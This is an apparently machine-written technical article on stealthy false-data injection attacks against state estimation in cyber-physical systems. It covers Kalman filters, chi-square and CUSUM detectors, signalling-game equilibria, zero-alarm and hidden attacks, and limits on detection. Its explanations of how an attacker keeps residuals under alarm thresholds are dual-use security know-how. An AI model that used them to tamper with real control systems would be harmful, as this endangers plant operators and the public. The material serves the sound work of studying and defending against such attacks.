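# Signalling games between stealthy attackers and defenders in cyber-physical state estimation

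## State estimation, false data and signalling games: the background

A cyber-physical system is a physical process controlled by computers, such as a robot arm, a chemical plant or a power grid. In a continuous loop, sensors measure the process, controllers compute commands, and actuators (motors, valves, switches) carry them out. Someone who breaks into an office network usually wants data. Attacks on cyber-physical systems mainly target safety, reliability and function, and can injure people, according to *Deterministic and Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2026).

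Controllers can rarely measure the state of a process directly. They estimate it from a mathematical model and noisy sensor readings, a task called state estimation, and act on the result. Small errors in the readings are normal, so a careful attacker can hide false data among them. The defender must then decide whether to trust a reading without knowing who sent it. Economists have studied such decisions as signalling games since the 1970s, and security researchers now apply these games to attacks on state estimation.

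### The linear model and the Kalman filter

Most of the theory concerns linear systems with random noise. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, write such a system as

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + v_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at time step $k$ (such as a position and a speed), $u_k$ is the control input and $y_k$ is the sensor reading. The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves without input, $B$ describes how the input changes the state, and $C$ describes which parts of the state the sensors measure. The process noise $w_k$ disturbs the physical process, as a gust of wind disturbs a drone, while the measurement noise $v_k$ disturbs only the reading. Bai and colleagues assume that both are Gaussian with mean zero and independent across time steps.

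The standard way to estimate the state of such a system is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. It needs only its last estimate, not the whole history of readings. The filter first predicts the next state by running the model forward one step with the noise left out. When a new reading arrives, the filter corrects the prediction by moving it part of the way towards that reading. The difference between the reading and its predicted value is the residual (many papers call it the innovation), and the gain determines how much of the residual goes into the correction. For a linear system with Gaussian noise, no other estimator has a smaller mean squared error.

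A cart on a rail makes a convenient example. Let its position be a single number, let $A = B = C = 1$, and let both noises have variance 1. Write $P$ for the variance of the prediction error. The reading adds its own noise, so the residual has variance $P + 1$. The gain is the share of that variance which comes from the prediction error, $K = P/(P+1)$. After the correction an error variance of $(1-K)P = P/(P+1)$ remains, and then the process noise of the next step adds 1 to it:

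$$P_{\text{next}} = \frac{P}{P+1} + 1.$$

Starting from $P = 1$, this gives 1.5, then 1.6, then 1.615, and it soon stops changing. At the fixed point $P^2 = P + 1$, so the prediction variance is $(1+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 1.618$, the golden ratio. The residual variance is 2.618 and the gain is 0.618. The coincidence has attracted some attention in its own right: Byström, Lystad and Nyman (2010), in *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem*, trace it to work by Benavoli and colleagues a year earlier. The general steady-state equations in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) give the same values when every matrix in them equals 1. (Bai and colleagues merge the two steps into one equation, which puts an extra factor $A$ into their gain. With $A = 1$ it makes no difference.)

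Suppose the filter predicts that the cart is at 10 and the sensor reads 12. The residual is 2, and the new estimate is 10 + 0.618 × 2, or about 11.24. The standard deviation of the residual is the square root of 2.618, about 1.62, so a residual of 2 is ordinary, but one of 8 would be unusual.

That comparison is the basis of attack detection. If the model is right and nobody interferes, the residuals of a filter in steady state are independent draws from the same zero-mean Gaussian distribution with known covariance $CPC^\top + \Sigma_v$, where $\Sigma_v$ is the covariance of the measurement noise. The defender can therefore test for residuals that don't fit this distribution. The most common test, the chi-square test, squares each residual, scales it by its normal covariance and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. But noise also helps the attacker because, as Bai and colleagues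 point out, it leaves room to tamper with readings and inputs within the range of error that the defender already accepts.

### Where false data enters

The review *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) gives physical spoofing as an example of an attack on a sensor, in which the attacker misleads the sensor from outside without breaking into it. The work it surveys usually assumes that the attacker can reach only some sensors, because large systems are spread out and attackers have limited resources.

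An attacker's second point of entry is the network between the components, where they can alter readings in transit, replay old ones or block the traffic altogether. They can also eavesdrop on the network, which does not change the system's behaviour. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) still treats eavesdropping as a key form of attack, because attackers can use what they learn to design a stealthy attack later.

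An attacker may compromise the estimator itself, which can then report a false state even when the sensor readings are correct. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) addresses this case and uses a digital twin, a model that runs alongside the physical system, to check the estimator's reports.

Unlike attacks on measurements, actuator attacks can leave every sensor reading true. The attacker replaces the controller's command, so the process moves differently, but the filter goes wrong because it still predicts from the original command. Bai and colleagues study this case and remark that it has received much less attention than attacks on measurements, perhaps because it is harder. *Sparsity in control problems* attributes the small literature to the way such an attack mixes with the system's dynamics.

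Wherever the false data enters, it usually does its damage through the controller. A typical controller multiplies the estimated state $\hat{x}$ by a fixed gain $L$ and pushes in the opposite direction, applying $u = -L\hat{x}$. For linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the separation principle allows an engineer to design $L$ as if the state were known exactly and then plug in the Kalman estimate. The controller therefore acts on the estimate as if it were the true state.

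The cart example shows how a false reading affects both the estimate and the cart's position. Suppose the controller should hold the cart at 0 and weights position errors and control effort equally. The formulas of Byström and colleagues then give a long-run feedback gain that is also 0.618. The cart is at 0 and the filter predicts 0, but a false reading arrives that is too high by 1. Ignoring noise, the estimate becomes 0.618 and the controller applies an input of −0.382. This moves the cart to −0.382, while the filter predicts 0.236. If the next reading is honest, the estimation error shrinks from 0.618 to 0.236, and it keeps shrinking after that. One false reading therefore does little lasting harm here. An attacker who wants more than a brief disturbance has to keep interfering, and the defender gets a new residual to test at every step.

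### Why fault detection is not enough

Engineers were detecting broken sensors and actuators long before anyone worried about attacks. Faults come from wear or accident and do not depend on how the detector works, so the designer can learn what they look like and how often they occur, and choose a threshold that balances missed faults against false alarms.

Suppose the defender of the cart raises an alarm when a residual exceeds three standard deviations, about 4.85. A sticking sensor's residuals don't depend on the threshold, so lowering it to two standard deviations will catch more of these faults but also cause more false alarms. An attacker who knows about the change can stay below the new threshold. The lower threshold still helps the defender, because smaller errors do less damage, but records of past attacks are now a poor guide to what it will catch, because those attackers were adapting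 to the old one.

Game theory suits problems in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, describe the players as strategic, meaning that each chooses its actions by anticipating the others', and compare the kinds of game common in security. In a Stackelberg game, one side moves first and the other sees the move before responding, which suits a defender whose settings an attacker can discover. In a Nash game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. In a signalling game, a sender with private information sends a message, and the receiver acts on it without knowing that information. This fits a defender who receives a report from a sensor or an estimator that an attacker may control.

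The solution of such a game is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. It does not predict what a particular attacker will do, and it assumes that the players know a great deal. In the basic model of Zhang and colleagues, both players know everything about the game except the sender's private information, including the payoffs and the probability of meeting each type of sender. Bai and colleagues study a detection problem rather than a signalling game, but they similarly assume that the attacker knows the system matrices and the noise covariances.

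### Signals that cost something, and talk that does not

The economic theory of signalling began with *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which models an employer who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In Spence's example, one group of applicants has a productivity of 1 and the other has a productivity of 2. Acquiring $y$ units of education costs an applicant $y$ in the first group and $y/2$ in the second, and it does not make either more productive. The employer pays each applicant a wage equal to the productivity he expects of them.

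Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least $y^*$ of education has productivity 2 and everyone else has productivity 1. Low-productivity workers will get no education if $1 > 2 - y^*$, and high-productivity workers will get exactly $y^*$ if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold whenever $y^*$ lies between 1 and 2. Education then reveals productivity perfectly, and the employer's belief is self-confirming, because the people he hires are as productive as he expected. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would respond to the wage offer in the same way, and the employer could not use education to tell them apart.

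The same market has other equilibria. Suppose half the applicants belong to each group, $y^*$ is 1.5, and the employer now believes that applicants with less education than $y^*$ are an even mixture of the two groups, so he pays them a wage of 1.5. A productive applicant who acquired the education would earn 2 and pay 0.75 for it, which leaves only 1.25, so nobody acquires any. The employer's belief about educated applicants is never contradicted, because he never meets one. Both groups are better off than in the first equilibrium with the same $y^*$, where the productive group keeps 1.25 and the other group 1.

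Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied messages that do not directly affect either side's payoff, which economists call cheap talk. For example, an adviser may know a number between 0 and 1 and always want the listener to act on a slightly higher one. The listener cannot trust an exact figure, because the adviser would inflate it, but the adviser may still be able to say credibly whether the number is in a low or a high range. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender divides the possible values into intervals and in effect reports only the interval. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the messages can convey. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them, so the theorem still holds.

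Kreps and Sobel (1994) note in their handbook chapter *Signalling* that cheap-talk games always have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. This is a problem for a defender because malicious software can usually send a normal-looking number as easily as an uncompromised sensor can, and the attacker wants the defender to make the wrong decision.

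### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, with an honest or a malicious sensor

In a signalling game, the sender's private information is called its type. Here the sender is a sensor, and its type is either honest or malicious. The type is drawn at random, with prior probability $p$ that the sensor is malicious. The sensor knows its type and sends a message $m$. The defender sees the message, forms a belief $\mu$, the probability that the sensor is malicious given $m$, and then accepts or rejects the message.

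A perfect Bayesian equilibrium has to meet three conditions. Each type of sender does as well as it can, given how the defender responds to messages. The defender's response to every message is the best one available, given the belief that goes with that message. And the belief follows Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies:

$$\mu(m) = \frac{p\,\sigma(m \mid \text{malicious})}{p\,\sigma(m \mid \text{malicious}) + (1-p)\,\sigma(m \mid \text{honest})},$$

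where $\sigma(m \mid \cdot)$ is the probability with which a type sends the message $m$. If neither type ever sends $m$, the denominator is zero and the definition allows any belief.

To see what equilibria look like, suppose that a report is either ordinary (close to the filter's prediction) or extreme (far from it). An honest sensor reports what it measures, which in this example is ordinary, so only a malicious sensor has a choice. The attacker gains 2 if the defender accepts an ordinary false report and nothing if the defender rejects it. For an extreme false report, the attacker gains 4 if the defender accepts it and $d$ if the defender rejects it, because the operators must then run the process without that sensor. The defender loses 3 by accepting a malicious report and 1 by rejecting an honest one. If the defender believes the sensor is malicious with probability $\mu$, the expected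 loss is $3\mu$ from accepting and $1-\mu$ from rejecting, so the defender rejects when $\mu$ exceeds the belief threshold of 1/4.

Let $p = 0.1$ and $d = 1$. If the malicious sensor imitates the honest one, the defender learns nothing from an ordinary report, keeps its prior belief of 0.1 and accepts. The attacker gets a payoff of 2, more than the 1 it would get from an extreme report that the defender rejects. Both types behave identically, so this is a pooling equilibrium.

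If the disruption is worth more to the attacker, with $d = 3$, sending an extreme report is better than imitating an honest sensor, even though the defender is certain to reject the report. The malicious sensor then sends extreme reports and the honest one sends ordinary reports, so the defender can tell them apart. This is a separating equilibrium. As in Spence's job market, it exists because the type that would have to imitate the other does better by not doing so.

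In the third case, $d$ is 1 again and the prior rises to 0.4. Pooling no longer works, because the belief after an ordinary report would be 0.4, the defender would reject, and the attacker would do better with an extreme report. Separation does not work either, because the defender would then trust every ordinary report and the attacker would start to send them. In equilibrium, the malicious sensor instead sends an ordinary report half the time. The belief after an ordinary report is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4, exactly the threshold, so the defender is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. The defender accepts half of the ordinary reports, so the attacker's average payoff from an ordinary report is 1, the same as from an extreme report. This equilibrium is partially separating, since the two types differ only in how often they send each report. An ordinary report lowers the defender's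 belief that the sensor is malicious from 0.4 to 0.25.

| Prior $p$ | Attacker's gain from disruption $d$ | What the malicious sensor sends | Belief after an ordinary report | Defender's response to an ordinary report | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | always ordinary | 0.1 | accept | pooling |
| 0.1 | 3 | always extreme | 0 | accept | separating |
| 0.4 | 1 | ordinary half the time | 0.25 | accept half the time | partially separating |

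The names vary a little. Zhang and colleagues call the mixed case partially pooling, and lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare call it semi-separating.

In the pooling case no extreme report ever arrives, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the defender should believe on receiving one. The equilibrium still depends on that belief, because if the defender accepted an extreme report as honest, the attacker would send one and receive a payoff of 4. Here the defender should clearly attribute an extreme report to the attacker, since an honest sensor would not have sent it. In most signalling games, more than one belief is reasonable. The job-market game in the MIT slides has a continuum of separating equilibria and another of pooling equilibria. Kreps and Sobel trace much of this multiplicity to the receiver's freedom to believe the worst about any message that nobody sends. Game theorists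 have proposed extra rules to narrow the choice. The best known, the intuitive criterion, excludes beliefs that attribute an unexpected message to a type that could not gain from sending it. Such rules work where sending a message lowers some types' payoffs more than others', but they exclude nothing in pure cheap talk.

The sensor game is not pure cheap talk, because an extreme report disrupts the process whatever the defender does. Without that effect, the attacker would get 2 from acceptance and 0 from rejection whatever it had sent. Separation would then be impossible, because the malicious sensor could always copy the honest one without lowering its payoff. With a prior of 0.4, the defender would reject every report, making even a good sensor useless. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, observe that cheap-talk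 games assume deception carries no penalty for the sender and cannot be detected. The first assumption may be about right for a compromised sensor, but the second is too pessimistic where a residual test also checks the reports, even if the test sometimes misses an attack or raises a false alarm.

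## How the chi-square detector decides, and what it lets through

Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, attribute the chi-square detector's popularity to its simplicity and ease of analysis, but an attacker who knows the model and the threshold can analyse it as easily as an engineer can.

### From residual to alarm

With one sensor, the defender divides the residual by its normal standard deviation and squares the result. For $m$ sensors the general form is

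$$z_k = r_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} r_k, \qquad \text{alarm if } z_k > h,$$

where $r_k$ is the vector of residuals at step $k$, $\Sigma$ is its normal covariance and $h$ is the threshold. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ puts noisy and precise sensors on the same scale. It also accounts for correlation. Suppose two residuals each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually err in the same direction. If both equal 1, $z$ is only about 1.1. If one equals 1 and the other −1, $z$ is 10, because this combination rarely occurs by chance.

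Without an attack, $z$ is the sum of $m$ squared independent standard Gaussian variables, so it has a chi-square distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom, mean $m$ and variance $2m$. The false-alarm rate α is the probability that $z$ exceeds $h$ when there is no attack, so the defender picks an acceptable α and looks up the corresponding threshold. For one sensor, *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) gives thresholds of 6.63 for a 1% rate, 3.84 for 5% and 1.64 for 20%. The same values apply to a thermometer and a speedometer because the scaling has removed the units. With two sensors the 5% threshold is 5.99, so in the example above the equal residuals pass and the opposite ones raise an alarm.

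The cart from the previous section has a residual standard deviation of 1.62. Since 3.84 is 1.96 squared, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the residual is more than 3.17 from zero. It produces one false alarm every twenty steps on average, or about 4,300 a day at one reading per second, which is far too many for most operators. With the three-standard-deviation rule ($h = 9$), the number falls to about 230 a day, but the detector misses more attacks.

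### How often a shifted residual raises an alarm

Suppose an attack shifts the residual by a constant δ standard deviations and leaves the noise unchanged. The scaled residual is then δ plus a standard Gaussian variable, and the detection rate β is the probability that this sum lies outside $\pm\sqrt{h}$:

$$\beta = \Phi(\delta - \sqrt{h}) + \Phi(-\delta - \sqrt{h}),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For δ = 1 and $\sqrt{h}$ = 1.96, this gives 0.1685 + 0.0015, or 17%.

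| Shift of the residual, in standard deviations | Shift for the cart | Steps with an alarm, α = 5% | Steps with an alarm, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.62 | 17% | 6% |
| 2 | 3.24 | 52% | 28% |
| 3 | 4.85 | 85% | 66% |

Under such a shift, $z$ follows a non-central chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared Gaussian variables whose means are not all zero. Its parameters are the degrees of freedom and the non-centrality $\lambda = s^\top \Sigma^{-1} s$, where $s$ is the shift of the residual vector. With one sensor, λ is δ². The mean of $z$ rises from $m$ to $m + \lambda$, and the detection rate depends on the shift only through λ. Adding sensors that the attack does not affect makes detection harder, because they add noise to the sum and raise the threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a shift with λ = 4 triggers an alarm in 52% of steps with one sensor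 but in 21% with ten.

A constant sensor error usually causes a shift in the residual that changes over time, because the filter gradually adjusts to the false readings. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Dong and Teixeira, 2026) gives a general formula for the shift that remains. Applied to the cart, it shows that a sensor that suddenly reads 1 too high shifts the residual by 1 in the first step, then by 0.38, 0.15 and 0.06. After a few steps the residuals look normal again, but the position estimate is wrong by almost 1. Under the model, this sensor error is indistinguishable from a cart that really is one unit further along the rail. If the process instead lost half its displacement at every step ($A = 0.5$), about 65% of the shift would remain, and the detector could detect it for as long as the error lasted.

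### Tests with a memory

A small, persistent shift is easier to detect over many steps than in one, so the windowed chi-square test adds up the last $\ell$ values of $z$. Without an attack, this sum has a chi-square distribution with $m\ell$ degrees of freedom, so the defender can still look up the threshold. For one sensor, a window of ten steps and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 18.31. Once the window has filled, a constant shift of one standard deviation raises an alarm in about 54% of steps, compared with 17% for the one-step test.

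The ten-step window is worse than the one-step test at catching brief disturbances. If a single residual shifts by three standard deviations, the one-step test has an 85% chance of raising an alarm in that step. The ten-step window has only a 49% chance, because nine ordinary residuals dilute the unusual one.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. It updates a running total,

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + z_k - b),$$

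and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold τ, after which it starts again from zero. The constant $b$, called the bias, keeps the total from growing in normal operation. With one sensor, $z$ averages 1, so a bias of 1.2 pulls the total down by 0.2 per step on average. A shift of one standard deviation raises the average of $z$ to 2, and the total then climbs by 0.8 per step until it reaches τ.

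In a second 2017 paper, *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths prove that, without an attack, the total stays bounded in mean square if $b$ is larger than the number of sensors. No exact formula links τ to the false-alarm rate, so they approximate the total with a finite-state Markov chain. In their chemical reactor simulations, a target rate of 2% gave actual rates between 1.8% and 2.0%.

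They also compare the two detectors by the damage an attack can do without raising an alarm. For a stable process, their upper bound on the long-run estimation error is proportional to $\sqrt{h}$ under the one-step test and to $\sqrt{b}$ under CUSUM. With two sensors and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, $h$ lies between 9.2 and 4.6, while $b$ can be close to 2, so CUSUM can lower the bound by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. They report "at least two times", which does not follow from their formula. The advantage shrinks when the bias $b$ is set more cautiously. In the reactor simulation, where $b$ is twice its minimum, the factor is 1.28.

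Tunga and colleagues place the windowed test between these two. With three sensors and a 5% false-alarm rate, the one-step threshold is 7.81. A window of four steps has a threshold of 21.03, or 5.26 per step, and a window of fifty has one of 179.58, or 3.59 per step. As the window grows, the allowance per step approaches 3, the smallest bias that CUSUM can use. The damage from a constant undetected attack varies with the square root of this allowance, so it falls by 18% with the shorter window and by 32% with the longer one. (The printed formula takes the root of the threshold before dividing by the window length, but the paper's limit theorem holds only if the root covers the whole ratio.)

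These comparisons assume an attack that stays constant over time. Tunga and colleagues leave open whether such an attack is the worst case, and it may not be, because a four-step window lets through an isolated value almost three times as high as the one-step threshold. A defender worried about both slow and sudden attacks can run two tests side by side, but this produces more false alarms.

CUSUM has another advantage that the bounds do not reflect. An attacker who wants to stay just below its threshold needs to know the current total, which the detector never sends over the network. Murguia and Ruths regard this as a built-in security benefit, although their worst-case analysis assumes that the attacker knows the total.

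### Attacks that raise no alarms and attacks that raise the usual number

An attack that keeps every residual below the threshold is called a zero-alarm attack. Murguia and Ruths point out in their paper on reachable sets that real systems always have some false alarms, so if the alarms stop completely, something is probably wrong. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of 90 steps in a row without an alarm is about 1%, so a defender who keeps count would become suspicious fairly soon. With a 1% rate, the same level of suspicion takes about 460 steps. Lowering the false-alarm rate makes the operators' work easier, but it also makes a suspicious absence of alarms harder to notice.

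A hidden attack avoids this problem by keeping the alarm rate exactly at its normal value. *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) explains that such attacks are more dangerous because the false data can be arbitrarily large in the steps that do raise an alarm. The alarm records that $z$ exceeded the threshold but not by how much. An operator who expects an alarm in one step out of twenty and looks only at the count will treat a residual of 2 standard deviations and one of 200 as the same event.

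*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) tested how much this matters in simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate. The range of possible errors can in principle grow without limit, but it grew noticeably only when $z$ reached ten or a hundred times the threshold during the alarms. Anyone who looks at the residuals themselves can easily spot values that large, so hidden attacks are a serious threat mainly to a defender who monitors only the alarm rate.

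Murguia and Ruths propose to monitor the mean and covariance of the residuals as well. If both stay at their normal values, the average of $z$ stays at $m$, so by Markov's inequality the probability that $z$ exceeds a value $c$ is at most $m/c$. For one sensor, $z$ must stay below 25 in at least 96% of steps and below 50 in at least 98%. This limit is loose, since in normal operation $z$ stays below about 4.2 in 96% of steps, but monitoring the alarm rate alone provides no such limit.

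### Reachable sets

The defender cannot tell from the alarm rate how far wrong the estimate could be, so researchers compute a reachable set, which contains every estimation error an attacker could cause while keeping the detector at or near its normal alarm rate. Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in *Integrity attacks on cyber-physical systems*, treat this as a constrained control problem in which the attacker steers the system within limits set by the detector. Mo and Sinopoli (2016), in *On the Performance Degradation of Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealthy Integrity Attacks*, use ellipsoids to calculate the largest disturbance an attacker can cause by controlling some of the sensors. Their attacker may raise the alarm rate slightly. Murguia and Ruths require the rate to stay exactly the same, but assume that the attacker controls every sensor and knows the model, the filter and the detector.

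Whether the set is bounded depends mainly on whether the process is stable. The filter normally uses each residual to correct the estimate, but an attacker who determines the residuals cuts this feedback. The error then evolves as the process would without correction, plus a push at each step whose size the detector limits. Old pushes fade if the process is stable, so their total stays finite, but they grow if it is unstable.

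The table shows how strong this effect is in the cart model. For each value of $A$, it gives the largest contribution that a zero-alarm attack can make to the prediction error when α is 5%. Both noise variances stay at 1, and the Kalman filter is recomputed for each $A$.

| Process | Normal standard deviation of the prediction error | Largest error from a zero-alarm attack |
|---|---|---|
| $A = 0.5$ (displacements fade quickly) | 1.06 | 1.5 |
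| $A = 0.9$ (displacements fade slowly) | 1.22 | 16.6 |
| $A = 1$ (the cart) | 1.27 | no limit; grows by up to 1.96 per step |
| $A = 1.1$ (unstable) | 1.33 | no limit; grows exponentially |

The four systems are almost equally accurate in normal operation, so a defender who looks only at that accuracy would not notice the difference. The threshold $h$ matters much less. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the finite entries by 31%, because they depend on the square root of $h$. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% lowers them by only 35%.

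Gaussian noise complicates the definition of the set because it can take any value, so no error is strictly impossible. Murguia and Ruths therefore restrict the noise and the scaled residual to ranges, and each falls within its range with a chosen probability $p$. When $p$ equals 1 − α, the limit on the scaled residual is the detector's threshold. A higher $p$ also includes steps that raise alarms, and the set is then finite only if the defender monitors more than the alarm rate. The probability applies to each step separately. With $p$ = 0.95, the noise stays within its range for 100 steps in a row less than 1% of the time, so the set is not a 95% guarantee for a whole run.

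The exact shape of the set is usually too hard to compute, so Murguia and Ruths enclose it in an ellipsoid. Errors outside the ellipsoid are impossible under the stated restrictions, but some errors inside it may be impossible too. *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems* (2018) uses the size of such a set as a measure of security, so engineers can compare designs before an attack.

### Checking some of the messages

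Making sure that some of the readings are genuine can restore a bound for an unstable process. A sensor can attach a message authentication code, a short string computed from the reading and a secret key, so that the receiver can detect any change to the message. Doing this for every message is often impractical. The basic version of CAN, a network common in cars, carries only 64 bits of data per message, and the readings and codes have to share that space.

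*Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jovanov and Pajic, 2017) shows that authenticating sensor messages only occasionally can be enough to keep the estimation error bounded under a stealthy attack. This holds even if the attacker can alter every sensor's messages and knows in advance which ones will carry an authentication code. The result covers a broad class of detectors based on weighted sums of $z$, including the chi-square test. In three automotive case studies, authenticating fewer than 10% of the messages kept control performance satisfactory.

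Suppose every tenth reading from the cart is authenticated, and the attacker pushes the estimate as far as a zero-alarm attack allows during the nine steps in between. The error reaches about 17.6. The next reading is genuine, so the residual shifts by the whole accumulated error, almost eleven standard deviations, and an alarm is practically certain. To keep the probability of an alarm at that check down to 17%, the attacker must limit the error to 1.62 by then. Authentication therefore stops the error from accumulating, though the attacker can still do some harm between checks.

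The cart is an easy case because its sensor measures the whole state. When a sensor measures only part of the state, a single check may miss some of the error. Authentication also protects a reading only on its way from the sensor to the estimator. If someone heats a thermometer with a lighter, the thermometer will attach a valid code to the wrong temperature.

### Designing for the damage that goes undetected

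Detectors inherited from fault detection are designed for a high detection rate at a given false-alarm rate. Against an attacker who adapts, it may be better to minimise the error the attacker can cause without being detected, and several recent papers do this directly.

Designers can start with the filter's gain, which determines how strongly a false reading moves the estimate. A gain of zero would make the attacker powerless, but the filter would then ignore its sensors, so designers must also set a requirement for normal operation. In a two-state example, Murguia and Ruths limit how strongly noise may affect the residual and then minimise the ellipsoid, which reduces the main entry of the gain from 1.16 to 0.13. Such a filter also corrects genuine errors in the estimate more slowly, and their requirement does not fully account for this.

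Dong and Teixeira choose the gain that maximizes the detectability of the hardest-to-detect attack among all constant sensor biases that cause a given amount of harm. They measure detectability by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the normal and the shifted residual, which here is half the non-centrality λ. In the first step of an attack, the ordinary Kalman filter is optimal whichever sensors the attacker controls. The filter has not yet reacted to the bias, so only the normal spread of the residuals matters, and the Kalman filter minimizes that spread. For later steps the best gain has no such simple form, and they compute approximations.

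Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, ask when an undetected attack can do no more harm than ordinary noise. This matters for safety filters, which override dangerous commands and usually keep a margin based on the largest normal estimation error. Stafström and colleagues assume bounded noise, so a threshold with no false alarms exists. They prove that, with this threshold, the error bound under attack is at least as large as the normal bound, and that the two are equal only under a condition that rarely holds in practice. The actual errors may be smaller than these bounds, but the result suggests that a defender who wants the normal safety margin to cover attacks as well must accept some false alarms. No threshold is sufficient for an unstable process, so they recommend stabilising it first with a local controller.

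Feng, Lan and Shang (2025), in *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, design the detector to minimise the system's undetected deviation, subject to a cap on false alarms. They use recorded noise samples instead of assuming Gaussian noise, and require the cap to hold for every distribution within a small Wasserstein distance of the distribution of those samples. This distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

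They tested the design on a simulated system of three connected water tanks, with noise from a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian one. They compared it with a standard likelihood-ratio test whose threshold comes from the chi-square distribution. When the false-alarm rate was supposed to be at most 5%, the standard test raised false alarms in 13.32% of steps and the new one in 4.85%. With a limit of 3%, the rates were 9.02% and 1.26%. The false-alarm rates that engineers read off the chi-square table can therefore be badly wrong if the noise has heavy tails.

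In the case study, a stricter cap generally allowed a larger undetected deviation, as one would expect. But Feng and colleagues compare the two detectors only by their false alarms, so it is still unclear how much harm the new objective prevents compared with the standard test. Their optimisation also leaves out attacks that have no effect on the residual, since no choice of detector would reveal them.

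## What no detector can see: limits that do not depend on the test

A better test may catch an attack that passes the chi-square test, and a defender can always add more tests, so a limit on detection is more useful if it holds for every possible test. Bai and colleagues derived such a limit by comparing the readings that the defender would receive with and without an attack. If the two sets of readings are hard to tell apart, no method of processing them can reliably reveal the attack.

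### Detection as a hypothesis test

After $k$ steps the defender has $k$ readings and must choose between two hypotheses. Either there is no attack and the readings follow their usual distribution, or an attacker has replaced the control inputs and the readings follow a different one. A detector can be any rule that makes this choice from the $k$ readings, with no limit on computing power. Let $\alpha_k$ be its false-alarm probability and $\beta_k$ its detection probability. Both describe a single decision based on all $k$ readings, whereas the rates in the previous section mostly described alarms at each step.

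A high detection probability $\beta_k$ means little without the false alarm probability $\alpha_k$, because a detector that always raises an alarm has $\beta_k = \alpha_k = 1$. A detector that ignores the readings and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time has 5% for both. Bai and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector has $\beta_k > \alpha_k$ at any time $k$, so no detector does better than one that raises alarms at random. This requires the readings to have exactly the same distribution with and without the attack.

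Most attacks change the distribution at least slightly, and then the question is how quickly the defender can become confident. Consider only detectors that keep the probability of a miss, $1-\beta_k$, below a fixed level such as 5%. An attack is ε-stealthy if every such detector satisfies

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty} -\frac{1}{k}\ln \alpha_k \le \varepsilon.$$

The false-alarm probability cannot fall at an exponential rate faster than ε per step. A smaller ε means a stealthier attack. If ε is ten times smaller, the defender needs roughly ten times as many readings to reach the same confidence.

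### Why divergence sets the speed

For any set of readings, the defender can calculate how much more likely they are under the attack than in normal operation. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio when the attack is in progress:

$$D(\text{attack}\,\|\,\text{normal}) = \int f_{\text{attack}}(y)\,\ln\frac{f_{\text{attack}}(y)}{f_{\text{normal}}(y)}\,dy.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, under attack, of the log-likelihood ratio between the residual's distributions with and without the attack. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Suppose the residual $r$ is Gaussian with mean zero and unit variance, and the attack shifts its mean by $\delta$. The log-likelihood ratio is then $\delta r - \delta^2/2$. Under attack $r$ averages $\delta$, so the divergence is $\delta^2/2$. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations gives 0.005 per step.

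The Chernoff-Stein lemma connects this number to the false-alarm probability. Suppose the defender adds up the log-ratios over $k$ steps and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold $h$. Under attack, the total will be close to $kD$ in a long record, so setting $h$ slightly below $kD$ keeps misses rare. Without an attack, the exponential of the total has mean 1, so by Markov's inequality the total exceeds $h$ with probability at most $e^{-h}$. The false-alarm probability therefore falls roughly like $e^{-kD}$.

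No other test achieves a faster rate. Under attack, nearly all records have a total close to $kD$, so each is about $e^{-kD}$ times as likely in normal operation as under attack. A detector that catches most of these records therefore has a false-alarm probability of at least about $e^{-kD}$.

The textbook Chernoff-Stein lemma covers independent observations, but an attack can make successive readings depend on each other. *The Generalized Chernoff-Stein Lemma, Applications and Examples* (2025) extends the lemma to continuous and correlated data. Bai and colleagues use a version for ergodic data, for which long-run averages settle at the same values in every run.

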